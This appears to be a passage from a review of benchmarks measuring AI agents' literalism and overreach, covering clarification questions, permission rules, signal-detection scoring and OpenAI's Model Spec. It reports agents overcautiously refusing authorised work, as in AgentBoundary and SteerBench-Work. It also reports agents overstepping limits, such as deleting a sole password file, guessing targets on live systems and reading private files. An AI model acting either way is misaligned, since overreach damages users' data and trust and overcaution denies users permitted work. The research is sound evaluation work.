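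The standings don't show how many needless questions those agents ask. The benchmark is also a poor test of whether an agent knows when not to ask, because every task has something to ask about. The researchers excluded gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a usual default, such as three retries. In ordinary work, an agent that asked about those gaps would annoy users.

Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear only once the work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task and couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

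Agents did much better when the gap was obvious. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems. One version left out the goal, one left out technical requirements, and one replaced a precise term with a loose one. Eleven coding agents then talked to a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0%, although both are older than the models in the HiL-Bench paper.

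For the requirements they recovered, GPT5-Coder took an average of about 1.5 turns each and Qwen2.5-Coder about 2.4. A difference of about one turn hardly matters for a single requirement, but it adds up if an agent asks about ten of them separately. Together with the HiL-Bench results, these figures suggest that agents have less trouble wording a good question than realising, halfway through a job, that they need to ask one.

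### Inferring or asking

Neither of these benchmarks gives the agent a record of the user's past behaviour, which would make some questions unnecessary. Ning and colleagues provided one in their simulated iPhone and counted questions as well as results. Their tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user had, but the seven agents contacted the user just 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. Claude Opus 5 asked for 44.2% of those details, the highest share of any agent. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests were for something irrelevant, already in the history or already asked for.

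Some agents never noticed there was a choice to make. One, asked to book a round trip without being given dates, left the app's pre-filled dates in place. Others noticed and guessed anyway. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then justified guessing instead. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so an obvious obstacle seems to prompt more questions than a missing detail does.

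Giving agents more history made them ask fewer questions, and they skipped some they should have asked. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6% of the details that only the user had when it was given less of the history, and 21.2% when it was given all of it. A long record of past bookings may let an agent guess a plausible party size for tomorrow instead of asking.

The researchers then made two agents review the task and the history before starting, list what they couldn't work out, and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 5's requests covered 85.0% of the details that only the user had, up from 25.7%, and it completed 53.8% of the tasks correctly, up from 39.2%. But only 42.5% of its requests were necessary, down from 60.4%. Qwen3.8-27B's results changed in the same direction.

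Whether this is worthwhile depends on *c*. The figures imply that, over 100 tasks, Sonnet 5 made about 140 more requests, 87 of them needless, and got about 15 more tasks right. If each request takes the user ten seconds and each wrong result takes ten minutes to fix, the requests take 23 minutes and save almost two and a half hours, so the agent should ask even if it asks clumsily. If a wrong result takes only a minute to fix, the user loses time overall.

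### Limits the agent doesn't know about

Agents are least able to ask about a limit that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the others left the goal, the context (facts such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

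Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full version. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points. In those runs, the agents completed the task but violated the constraints, and nothing went wrong that might have made them stop and ask.

The agents got no replies to their questions, so the researchers estimated how much asking would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. By this estimate, asking would have led agents to complete much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. The researchers assumed that one question would reveal everything the user had left unsaid, which is generous, so the real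 benefit would probably be smaller.

The 73-point drop is harder to interpret because in some versions the researchers deleted a restriction from the request and then marked the agent down for breaking it. An agent that reads a file nobody told it to avoid hasn't necessarily overreached, and by the test of reasonable effort, the fault may lie with the user who left the restriction out. Reading the file would be different if it obviously held someone's passwords.

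How often agents asked questions, and how much those questions would have helped, varied more between harnesses than between models. A company may therefore be able to improve its agent's questions by changing the harness, without training a new model.

### Training agents to ask

Companies can also reward a model for asking good questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a missing piece of information and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned up to one point, depending on how many of the missing pieces it had asked about. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks.

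The two rewards for individual questions reflect a judgement about the user's time. Under them, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant, and the bonus at the end lowers that threshold further. That threshold may suit a colleague sitting at the next desk, but it would be too low for a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

A relevant question can still be useless. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose. Asking when they need to arrive might decide which flight to book.

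CLEAT trains an agent to recognise the difference by trying both options. From the same point in a task, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The average difference in the final score is the value of the question. A second, smaller model learns to predict this value, and the finished agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. This is close to Horvitz's comparison but uses measured results instead of estimated probabilities.

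CLEAT also accounts for how well the agent uses answers. An agent gains nothing by asking if it ignores the answer, and little if it would have guessed correctly. Its use of answers and the accuracy of its guesses both change during training, so CLEAT keeps remeasuring the value of asking as the agent improves.

With Qwen3-4B, a very small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On one set of travel tasks, it beat the best alternative method by 13.2 percentage points. These results don't show how much a leading model would gain. The method also needs a simulated user with a known goal, so that the agent can replay the same moment with and without the question, and the benchmark's designers decide how much to penalize asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that scores whole conversations and deducts points for length and ineffective questions,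 so it also requires a decision about how much to penalize demands on the user's attention.

### When the user doesn't know yet

All these methods assume that the user knows the answer. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a user who wants a poem about an animal but hasn't thought beyond that. When the assistant writes one about a dog, the user realises that they want the poem to be about a pet. They would be happiest with a cat but haven't realised that yet, so they couldn't answer if the assistant asked "what type of pet?"

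A single question can't recover the whole goal here, because the user can report only what they have already worked out. The user gets the idea of a pet from reading about the dog, and can think of a cat only after that. However well the assistant words its first question, the second preference doesn't exist yet when the user answers. In the calculation, the user bears *c* and the agent learns nothing useful.

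*Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating users as experts who can answer any question about what they want. It argues that people form many of their preferences as they learn about the options, particularly in areas they don't know well. Someone buying a first tent may have no view on its weight until they find out that the roomy one weighs six kilograms. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, includes preferences that form only when the agent brings up relevant information.

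It helps to give the user something to react to, as with the undecided owner of the Downloads folder. A draft poem or a list of three tents works as a question, which the user can answer by pointing to what they like. Offering one also has a small *L*, since a discarded draft harms nobody. But this method takes several rounds, so it is a poor choice for decisions that don't matter much to the user.

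### Rules set in advance

Users can avoid some questions by setting rules before the agent starts, such as "never delete anything". If the harness enforces a rule, the rule doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it should ask. Yan's experiment also tested whether such rules protect users from overreach. Of the simulated agent's 18 actions, seven were overreach and 11 were necessary for the day's tasks.

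One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had help from a language model, which let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group, of 35 people, set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

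The rules didn't reduce overreach. People who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for those who had the model's help. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules and full review remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rules and the model's help did not. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but leaving them out made the gap slightly larger.

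The main reason is that people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of those. Before the task, people had also named things the agent should never do. When their rules sent one of these actions back to them, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much more than the 40% approved by people who reviewed everything. Part of the gap could come from selection, since the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But "never" rules blocked only 31 overreaching actions. Even if people had seen all 31 as prompts and refused them, the approval rate would have been 58%. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

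The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time. Including the time spent writing rules, the rule-writers took 129 seconds on average and the people who reviewed everything took 142, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving might grow over months of use, since a user writes the rules only once. The language model's help cut the prompts slightly further, to 10, and users had no rules to write. The model could also compare each action with the task, whereas a rule about spending applies equally to the taxi the user asked for and the lounge pass they didn't ask for.

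The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 necessary ones. In the private information category, however, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 people chose that rule, though they couldn't have known in advance that the agent would have no good reason to look at private information.

Enforcing such rules on a real agent would add errors. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked by hand, but a working system has to determine for itself whether a tool deletes things or spends money. Yan built a system that did this by using a language model to read each tool's description. In simulations of "never" rules, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

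Software practitioners also set limits in advance, according to Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115. But they also watched the agent work and reviewed the results. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than allowing destructive actions or access to sensitive data. The study relies on practitioners' own accounts and didn't measure whether their limits prevented overreach.

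The practitioners' answers suggest why four broad categories weren't enough. Whether they granted permission depended on whether the action fitted the task and where the agent was running. A general rule about deletion covers neither, so it would treat deleting a temporary file in a test folder the same as deleting a customer database. Salerno and colleagues also want systems to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder with one command might reasonably try another.

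Yan suggests letting the agent propose narrower rules based on what users approve. If someone has repeatedly allowed messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to stop asking about that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired of clicking. Yan's version requires the user to confirm the new rule, but a tired user may click through that prompt too. Users would have more reason to read the prompt if it showed a few of the messages the rule would let through, including one they might not want to send.

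## Measuring literalism and overreach together

An agent that did nothing would have an overreach rate of 0% on AuthorizationBench, and one that did everything it could think of would miss few requirements on TiGanEval. A better score on either test may mean that the agent's judgement has improved, or just that it is making more of the mistakes that test doesn't count.

### Threshold and discrimination

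Suppose a test contains 100 cases in which the user would want the agent to take an extra step and 100 in which they wouldn't. Three invented agents get these results:

| Agent | Acts when the step is wanted | Acts when it is unwanted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Y | 50% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Z | 80% | 14% | 1.9 |

Z is clearly the best of the three, but researchers would have to count both missed needs and overreach to see it. X ties with Z on missed needs, and Y ties with Z on overreach.

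The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Imagine that an agent boils down the evidence in each case to a single number and acts if the number passes a threshold. The numbers tend to be higher when the step is wanted, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. To calculate it, convert each rate to a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and subtract:

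d′ = *z*(rate of acting when wanted) − *z*(rate of acting when unwanted)

For X this is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For Y it is 0 − (−1.08), also about 1.1. For Z it is 0.84 − (−1.08), or about 1.9.

X and Y are therefore about equally good at telling wanted steps from unwanted ones, but Y has a higher threshold for acting. A developer could probably make X behave like Y by instructing it to be more careful, which would prevent 26 unwanted actions and lose 30 wanted ones. To behave like Z, X would need better information or better judgement, not just a different threshold. For instance, it could open a file before deciding whether to delete it.

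The choice between X and Y depends on how much harm mistakes do. If wanted and unwanted cases are equally common, X is the better agent as long as an unwanted step does less than about 1.15 times as much harm as a wanted step does good. If unwanted cases are twice as common, that limit falls to about 0.58. In Kocielnik and colleagues' scheduling experiment, a slider moved a threshold of this kind, making the assistant flag more or fewer emails.

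Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found two real models that resemble X and Y. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, because a single changed detail makes acting wrong. It gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, the best results among 17 models. Gemini acted in 90.5% of the cases where it should have, but held back properly in only 65.4% of the others. Opus acted in 76.5% and held back properly in 79.0%. Although their overall scores are almost the same, a user who wants an agent to send bank transfers has good reason to prefer Opus.

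### DelegationBench

Pochampally built DelegationBench, published in October 2026, to measure both literalism and overreach. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

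Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. These are the models' results on those 149:

| Model | Same response as annotators | Acted when annotators wouldn't | Didn't act when annotators would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
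| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differ much more in how often they acted when annotators thought they shouldn't than in how often they held back when annotators thought they should act. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Flash-Lite is better at judging when to act and also has a higher threshold for acting.

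However, the benchmark doesn't cleanly separate judgement from readiness to act. Pochampally also measured how consistently each model was more ready to act in scenarios where the annotators would act than in the rest. The more often a model acted, the worse it did on this measure, with a correlation of about −0.95 across the ten models. A measure of judgement alone shouldn't depend so closely on readiness to act.

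### What the annotators accepted

In one matched pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 pm. One user has asked for this to resolve a conflict, while the other has only asked the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. Across the 12 pairs of this kind, every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action. The annotators' votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 unrequested cases a majority of annotators still thought the agent should act.

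A model that declined those eight actions lost marks for being too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to act fell by 91.7 points, so it must have taken very few of them. These eight scenarios therefore account for at least half of the cases in which Sol held back but the annotators would have acted.

The annotators may not have been right, since a third party's approval can't replace the user's. But how people ordinarily understand an instruction is evidence of what it implies. If nearly everyone took "review my calendar for conflicts" to include fixing them, an agent that fixed one would be within its authority. An even split among three students is far from that level of agreement.

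The annotators also disagreed. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and each chose a different response on the remaining seven. Their agreement on whether to act was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator matched the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, so a model that matched the majority 73% of the time did nearly as well as a person. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement varied by up to 25.3 points depending on which annotator Pochampally used as the reference, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

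### Why agreement can mislead

Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. The rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The comparison favors the rule, because Pochampally wrote it after looking at the scenarios, and it would probably do worse on new ones. Still, the result shows that a program can score well without understanding anything. The rule gave the same answer to both versions in 39 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' readiness to act changed in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of the pairs.

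High agreement and sensitivity to the right features didn't go together among the models either. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, but raising the stakes didn't change its readiness to act in any of the 12 pairs designed to test this. However, a review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When those 13 pairs were excluded, Claude Opus 4.8's measured response to higher stakes rose from 65 points to 100, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 41.7 to 12.0.

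The results also depended on how Pochampally asked the question. Ten models judged 48 scenarios in five formats that were meant to be equivalent, such as a menu with the options in a different order or a request for a free-form answer. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of choosing to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points between formats, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by at most 4.2.

Models were also more careful when judging an action than when doing the work. Pochampally gave them the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user, but without showing them the proposed action. All ten stopped to ask less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The tasks included no mention of permission, and the models had to think of an action themselves, so it's unclear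 which change made the difference. Some models may also have chosen a milder action that needed no permission. Still, a company that tests its agent only by asking "should you do this?" may conclude that the agent is more careful than it is in practice.

When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. The models could evidently follow a stated limit, so their trouble with the other scenarios came from having to infer the limit.

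### Vague requests and possible damage

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when an instruction is unclear. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, published that July, starts from 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a test server. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each job, 2,208 in all, and kept the system and the correct action the same across each job's versions. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared live system. A version with a vague target might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit.

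Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, by changing the wrong thing or by changing more than the job required. The paper's abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

Which agent looks worst depends on whether boundary violations are counted as a share of all runs or only of runs where the agent acted. Of the five combinations of model and harness, DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode crossed a boundary in the largest share of all runs (46.3%) but the smallest share of runs where it acted. It also did the job correctly most often, in 36.8% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same harness crossed a boundary in 27.9% of runs and did the job correctly in 19.8%, so DeepSeek had 18 points more violations and 17 points more successes. DeepSeek seems mainly to have been readier to act, since it acted in 83% of runs and Haiku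 in 48%.

Success rates fell most when the request left the target unclear. Agents that acted got the job right 67.9% of the time when the request named the target exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest. Unclear wording about the action mattered less, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can often work out what to do to a named object, but if three objects fit the description and nothing in the system distinguishes them, an agent that picks one is guessing.

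Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They should have required more certainty before acting on the live system, according to Horvitz's comparison of acting with asking. The benchmark has only two levels of damage and conveys them through the wording of the request, so a starker difference might have had more effect.

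Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, presumably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant, but they didn't consistently ask more when the action was vague. The harness also affected how often they asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user something in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues tested small or older models with confirmation prompts switched off, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a leading agent would ask when its user approves each step.

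*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured only overreach, using 500 harmless requests to coding agents. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another, which looks like an old leftover, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products in the paper's illustration deleted that file.

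Overreach rates on the benchmark ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before continuing. Agents in OpenHands also completed more of the stated tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which makes its results look somewhat better. They also didn't measure whether the agents missed anything the user needed but hadn't said.

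Qu and colleagues found that the wording of a test can hide overreach. In 76 scenarios, they compared requests that included a paragraph spelling out what the agent was allowed to touch with the same requests without it. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because removing the paragraph changed the rate by only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where many other features also varied. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because a person who checked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic judge's findings of overreach.

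*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is probably a coincidence. *SNARE* generated its scenarios to elicit overreach, so its figure doesn't estimate how often overreach happens in ordinary work either.

### Mistakes of caution

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, separated how risky a task looks from whether the agent is authorised to do it. They wrote 1,000 sets of four related tasks, each with one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but isn't. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised tasks, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that measured only unsafe actions. But it completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks.

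Yang and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms work largely like "a global caution control". For example, the standard version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks and acted unsafely in 2.6% of the unauthorised ones, while a version labelled "uncensored" completed 90.2% and acted unsafely in 33.6%. If completing a task counts as acting, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes authorised from unauthorised tasks, is about 1.6 for the standard version and 1.7 for the uncensored one. The two therefore differ almost entirely in their threshold for acting. This calculation is rough, since an agent can also fail to complete a task through lack of skill.

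Caution doesn't explain all the differences between models. Kimi K3 avoided unsafe actions as often as GPT-5.5 but completed twice as many of the authorised tasks that looked risky (58.7%). Yang and colleagues also trained a small additional model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned during the task. Across ten combinations of model and harness, it raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and the blocking of unauthorised actions by 5.4 points. Making an agent more or less cautious can't improve both rates at once, so the agents must have been better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

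The unauthorised tasks in AgentBoundary are disguised versions of harmful requests, including cybercrime. An agent that recognises a disguised crime might still send an unrequested email for an honest user, so the 99.5% figure isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 rarely overreaches in everyday work.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) also found far more mistakes of caution than of overreach. It described 106 moments at work when an agent is about to act, and asked models to choose whether to proceed or hold. The correct answer was to proceed in 56 cases and to hold in 50, so always proceeding would have scored 52.8% and always holding 47.2%. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models wrongly held authorised work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time.

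Many of the scenarios are based on public incidents. One is based on a government scheme that used averaged incomes to issue thousands of unlawful debt notices, and every model correctly held. In its counterpart, an agent wants to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm that the debt is real and the procedure lawful. Models wrongly held in 24 of the 30 combinations. In the counterpart to a case about credit limits, they wrongly held in all 30.

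These models may have been reacting to a familiar scandal instead of the evidence in front of them, but the prompt could also be responsible, because it told them to involve a person if the action was, among other things, external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice is arguably all three, so a model that held it may have been following the prompt. The gap in accuracy between the famous incidents and their counterparts also depended on the labels. It shrank from 34.6 points to about four when Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters, although models still made far more mistakes of caution overall.

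Pochampally's scenarios give some reason to think that models respond to the consequences of an action and not just to alarming words. In six sets of scenarios, the consequences changed the models' readiness to act at least as much as risky wording did. With code changes, the consequences made a difference of 94 points on average, compared with six for the wording.

The same model can look too cautious on one test and too bold on another. GPT-5.5 wrongly held up about 30% of authorised work in SteerBench-Work and left most of the risky-looking authorised tasks in AgentBoundary undone. But in AgentAbstain, when it handled the ordinary version of a task correctly, it still failed to hold back properly on the altered version about 40% of the time. A model that stops at anything alarming but misses subtle problems would do badly on both SteerBench-Work and AgentAbstain, because the first emphasises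 risks that somebody has already dealt with, while the second includes less obvious problems, such as two records that contradict each other.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in three tests

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also seem inconsistent at first. It had the lowest overreach rate of any configuration in AuthorizationBench, at 10.5%, but in DelegationBench it acted in 54.8% of the cases where the annotators would have asked or refused. In TiGanEval, it met every requirement on its first attempt in only 10.9% of the tasks with partial instructions.

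Part of the contrast comes from the choice of numbers. The 10.5% is Sol's best result. Its average in Zhang and colleagues' results is about 15%, still the lowest of their four models. The 10.9% is a strict measure, since Sol met nearly half of the individual requirements, and its success rate was only 64.1% even with complete instructions.

The format of Pochampally's questions explains little in Sol's case. Sol's readiness to act shifted by at most 8.3 points between formats, and it asked the user nearly as often when carrying out tasks (15.8%) as when judging them (19.2%).

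A better explanation is that the tests count different things as mistakes. AuthorizationBench counts actions that the user's instruction didn't cover. DelegationBench also counts actions that the user did request, if the annotators would have checked first because the action was permanent or the stakes were high. Sol almost never approved an action that nobody had requested, but on the clean pairs, higher stakes made it only 12 points less willing to act. It seems to treat a request as enough permission to do whatever was requested, even when a mistake would be serious. Such an agent would seldom overreach but would often act when a more careful assistant would have checked first.

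The results for Claude Sonnet 5, the only other model in both tests, fit this account. It overreached in about 18% of AuthorizationBench runs, slightly more often than Sol, but acted against the annotators' judgement in 36.5% of DelegationBench cases, much less often than Sol. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders on the two tests, as expected if the tests measure different faults.

A tendency to stick to the request could also explain why Sol missed so many unstated requirements in TiGanEval, but the evidence for this is weaker. Liu and colleagues had told the agents to look beyond the instruction, which should have helped Sol a lot if it had only been reluctant to do so. The prompt raised the share of requirements Sol met by 16.9 points, close to the smallest gain among the eight frontier models, so Sol may instead have been poor at finding what the instruction left out.

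Researchers could test these explanations with tasks in which an agent could be too literal or overreach. In the failing checkout example, a literal agent would omit the check for an earlier charge, an overreaching one would refund past customers without being asked, and a good one would include the check and ask about the refunds. With enough of these tasks, researchers could measure how often the same agent makes each error on the same work.

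### Newer models and developers' own tests

These results are already dated. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the researchers ran Sol and Sonnet 5, and Serdar and Mertayak closed their list of models on 8 June 2026. Newer agents do much better on HiL-Bench, but this could be because they judge better, ask more readily, or both. Newer models do not necessarily make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models mostly improved by holding back more reliably, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

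Developers publish some of their pre-release test results in documents called system cards. These results would be most useful if they showed, for the same set of tasks, both how often the model left authorised work undone and how often it did something the user hadn't allowed. A low rate of unauthorised actions by itself could come from a model that is overly cautious, as GPT-5.5 was in AgentBoundary.

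Outside tests remain useful even when developers publish their own. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide, in the user's place, whether an action may go ahead. Serdar and Mertayak point out that Anthropic evaluated this classifier on internal data, and they describe an independent test that used 128 prompts covering 253 actions. In that test, the classifier mostly erred by allowing actions it should have stopped, but it also blocked some safe ones. The prompts were deliberately vague about what the user had authorised, so some of the blocks may have been reasonable.

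## Which standard an assistant should be held to

Researchers must decide what an agent should have done before they can count its mistakes, and AuthorizationBench, DelegationBench and TiGanEval each use a different standard. An agent could do well by one standard and badly by another on the same task.

Users and companies could judge an assistant by any of four standards. They could require it to follow the literal words of the request, to do what a reasonable agent would understand the user to want, or to achieve what the user would want if fully informed. The fourth standard lets the assistant infer freely about the content of the work but requires clear authority for anything irreversible or visible to other people.

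### The case for each standard

The best argument for following a request literally starts from the user's right to decide what happens to their own files, money and messages. A request records a decision the user has made, while anything the agent infers is a prediction of what they would decide. If an agent should act only on the user's decisions, it should do only what the request literally states.

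A request seldom spells out the user's decision fully enough for an assistant to act on the words alone. "Clean up" could mean sorting the files or deleting them. Holding an assistant to the literal words works better for prohibitions. "Don't delete anything" needs little interpretation, and an agent that applies it too strictly usually just leaves some work undone. But an agent could still follow those words and defeat their purpose by overwriting every file with an empty one.

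The argument for the reasonable-agent standard is that users and agents can both work out in advance how a competent, careful person would understand a request. Before the work starts, users need to know how much to write, and agents need to know what the request covers. Neither can rely on a meaning that exists only in the other's head, so the request should cover what such a person would take it to cover.

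Holding an assistant to what a reasonable agent would infer assumes that competent people would understand a request in the same way, which DelegationBench's annotators often didn't. A reasonable agent would arguably notice when people would interpret a request differently, and ask, but the standard is then only as useful as the agent's sense of when people would disagree. The comparison with a person also needs adjusting for speed. A careful programmer might reasonably skip 10,000 lines of logs because of the time needed to read them, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that can read them in a minute.

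The informed-user standard works best when a request rests on a mistake. A request based on a false belief may not produce the result the user wants, and an assistant can often see that the belief is false. If its job is to help the user get that result, it should do what they would ask for if they knew the facts. The user with the failing checkout would have asked for a check for earlier charges if they had seen the logs.

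The fact that a user would want something done doesn't clearly mean that an agent may do it. A neighbour who takes a car without asking may be in the wrong even if the owner would have agreed. There may also be no single thing the user would want if informed, because a person who hears about a tent's weight before its size may choose a different tent than if they had heard the size first. The standard is also an unfair basis for blame, since it would fault an agent for missing a birthday that nobody had mentioned.

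The two-part standard relies on some mistakes being easier to recover from than others. A user can read and reject a draft based on a wrong guess, but may be unable to undo a mistaken deletion or an email to a client. Since inference generally improves the work, an agent should infer what the user wants when a wrong guess would be easy to correct, and get authorization when it wouldn't.

Wrong guesses about content can still do harm. The retry module was only content until somebody put it into service, and then it charged customers twice. An agent that is free to infer content without asking should therefore still have to check its work. The standard also misses intrusions that leave no trace. When Gemini 3.8 Flash read a private finance file in AuthorizationBench, it changed nothing and nobody else saw, but it was still overreach. A workable version would also have to require authority to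 access private information.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec, which it revised on 18 August and 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, as well as the ability to interpret specific instructions.

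In a passage of the October text that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model that follows only the literal instructions fails where its abilities matter most. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI's solution is to let what the user would likely want if informed affect what the model tells them. For example, the model can mention that a user may regret an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if they have already made the decision it predicts.

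OpenAI also added rules on how models should use memories and past conversations (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Under these rules, a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

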